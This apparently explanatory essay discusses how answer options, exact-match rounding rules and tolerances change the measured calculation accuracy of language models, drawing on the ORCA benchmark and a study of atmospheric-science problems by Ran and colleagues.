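Answer options could easily hide an error of this kind. One problem is to find how far downwind people could smell a chemical from a chimney, using a named set of coefficients for the spread of the plume. In 23 prose replies, models used a different published set, and 21 of these replies called it by the name in the question. Most got about 0.47 km, while the answer key gives 0.54 km. If the options had been 0.54, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 km, a model that got 0.47 km and chose the nearest option would have been marked correct. Ran and colleagues left this problem out of their statistics on the limits of the best models because the key itself uses one of several published approximations.

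### Rounding in open answers

The marking rule matters more when questions have no answer options. *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five models in October 2025, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 everyday questions without options. The questions covered subjects such as savings, body weight and electrical circuits. The models got between 45.2% and 63.0% right. Of the errors, 34.7% were in rounding or precision and 33.4% were in calculation.

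Herambourg and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched every digit displayed by an online calculator. One question asks for the body mass index of a woman who is 5 feet 3 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 31.874 but was marked wrong because it gave 31.8 instead of 31.9. Another question asks what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27. DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45, a rounding error, and ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, which the researchers classed as a calculation error although it is only 0.03% too high. In a multiple-choice exam, all three results would almost certainly have led to the right option.

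If the rounding errors had counted as right, the average score of the five models would have risen from about 54% to about 70%. Exact matching is reasonable for money, but it makes the results look much worse than they would under the 5% tolerance Ran and colleagues used. Four of the seven authors are on the research team of Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the answer key. The company has an interest in showing that people still need calculators. The study's figure of 34.7% is a share of errors, so it can't be compared with the error rates on the atmospheric problems.

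### Calculation failures behind right letters

An error audit that starts from wrong letters, as the MMLU-Pro audit did, can miss most of a model's calculation failures. On the 480 sound atmospheric problems, GPT-5.5 chose the wrong letter 68 times, but its computed answer failed the 20% tolerance 149 times; for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 17 and 97. The letters and programs came from separate replies, so a model may have worked out a few of the problems correctly in option mode even though its program failed. Still, an audit of only Gemini's 17 wrong choices would reveal little about its other failures. In the artificial procedures, too, many correct final answers followed a wrong step.

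Multiple choice can shrink the gap between calculation and recall in the same way if options help more with calculation. Ran and colleagues can't show whether they do, because their set has no recall questions. On the sound calculation problems, GPT-5.5 scored 85.8% with options and 69.0% without them, at 20% tolerance. If it scored, hypothetically, 95% on recall questions with options and 90% without, the error gap would be 9 points with options and 21 without. If removing the options lowered its recall score by 17 points as well, the gap would stay the same. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to hide the options on both kinds of question and mark the written answers to recall questions as carefully as the numbers.
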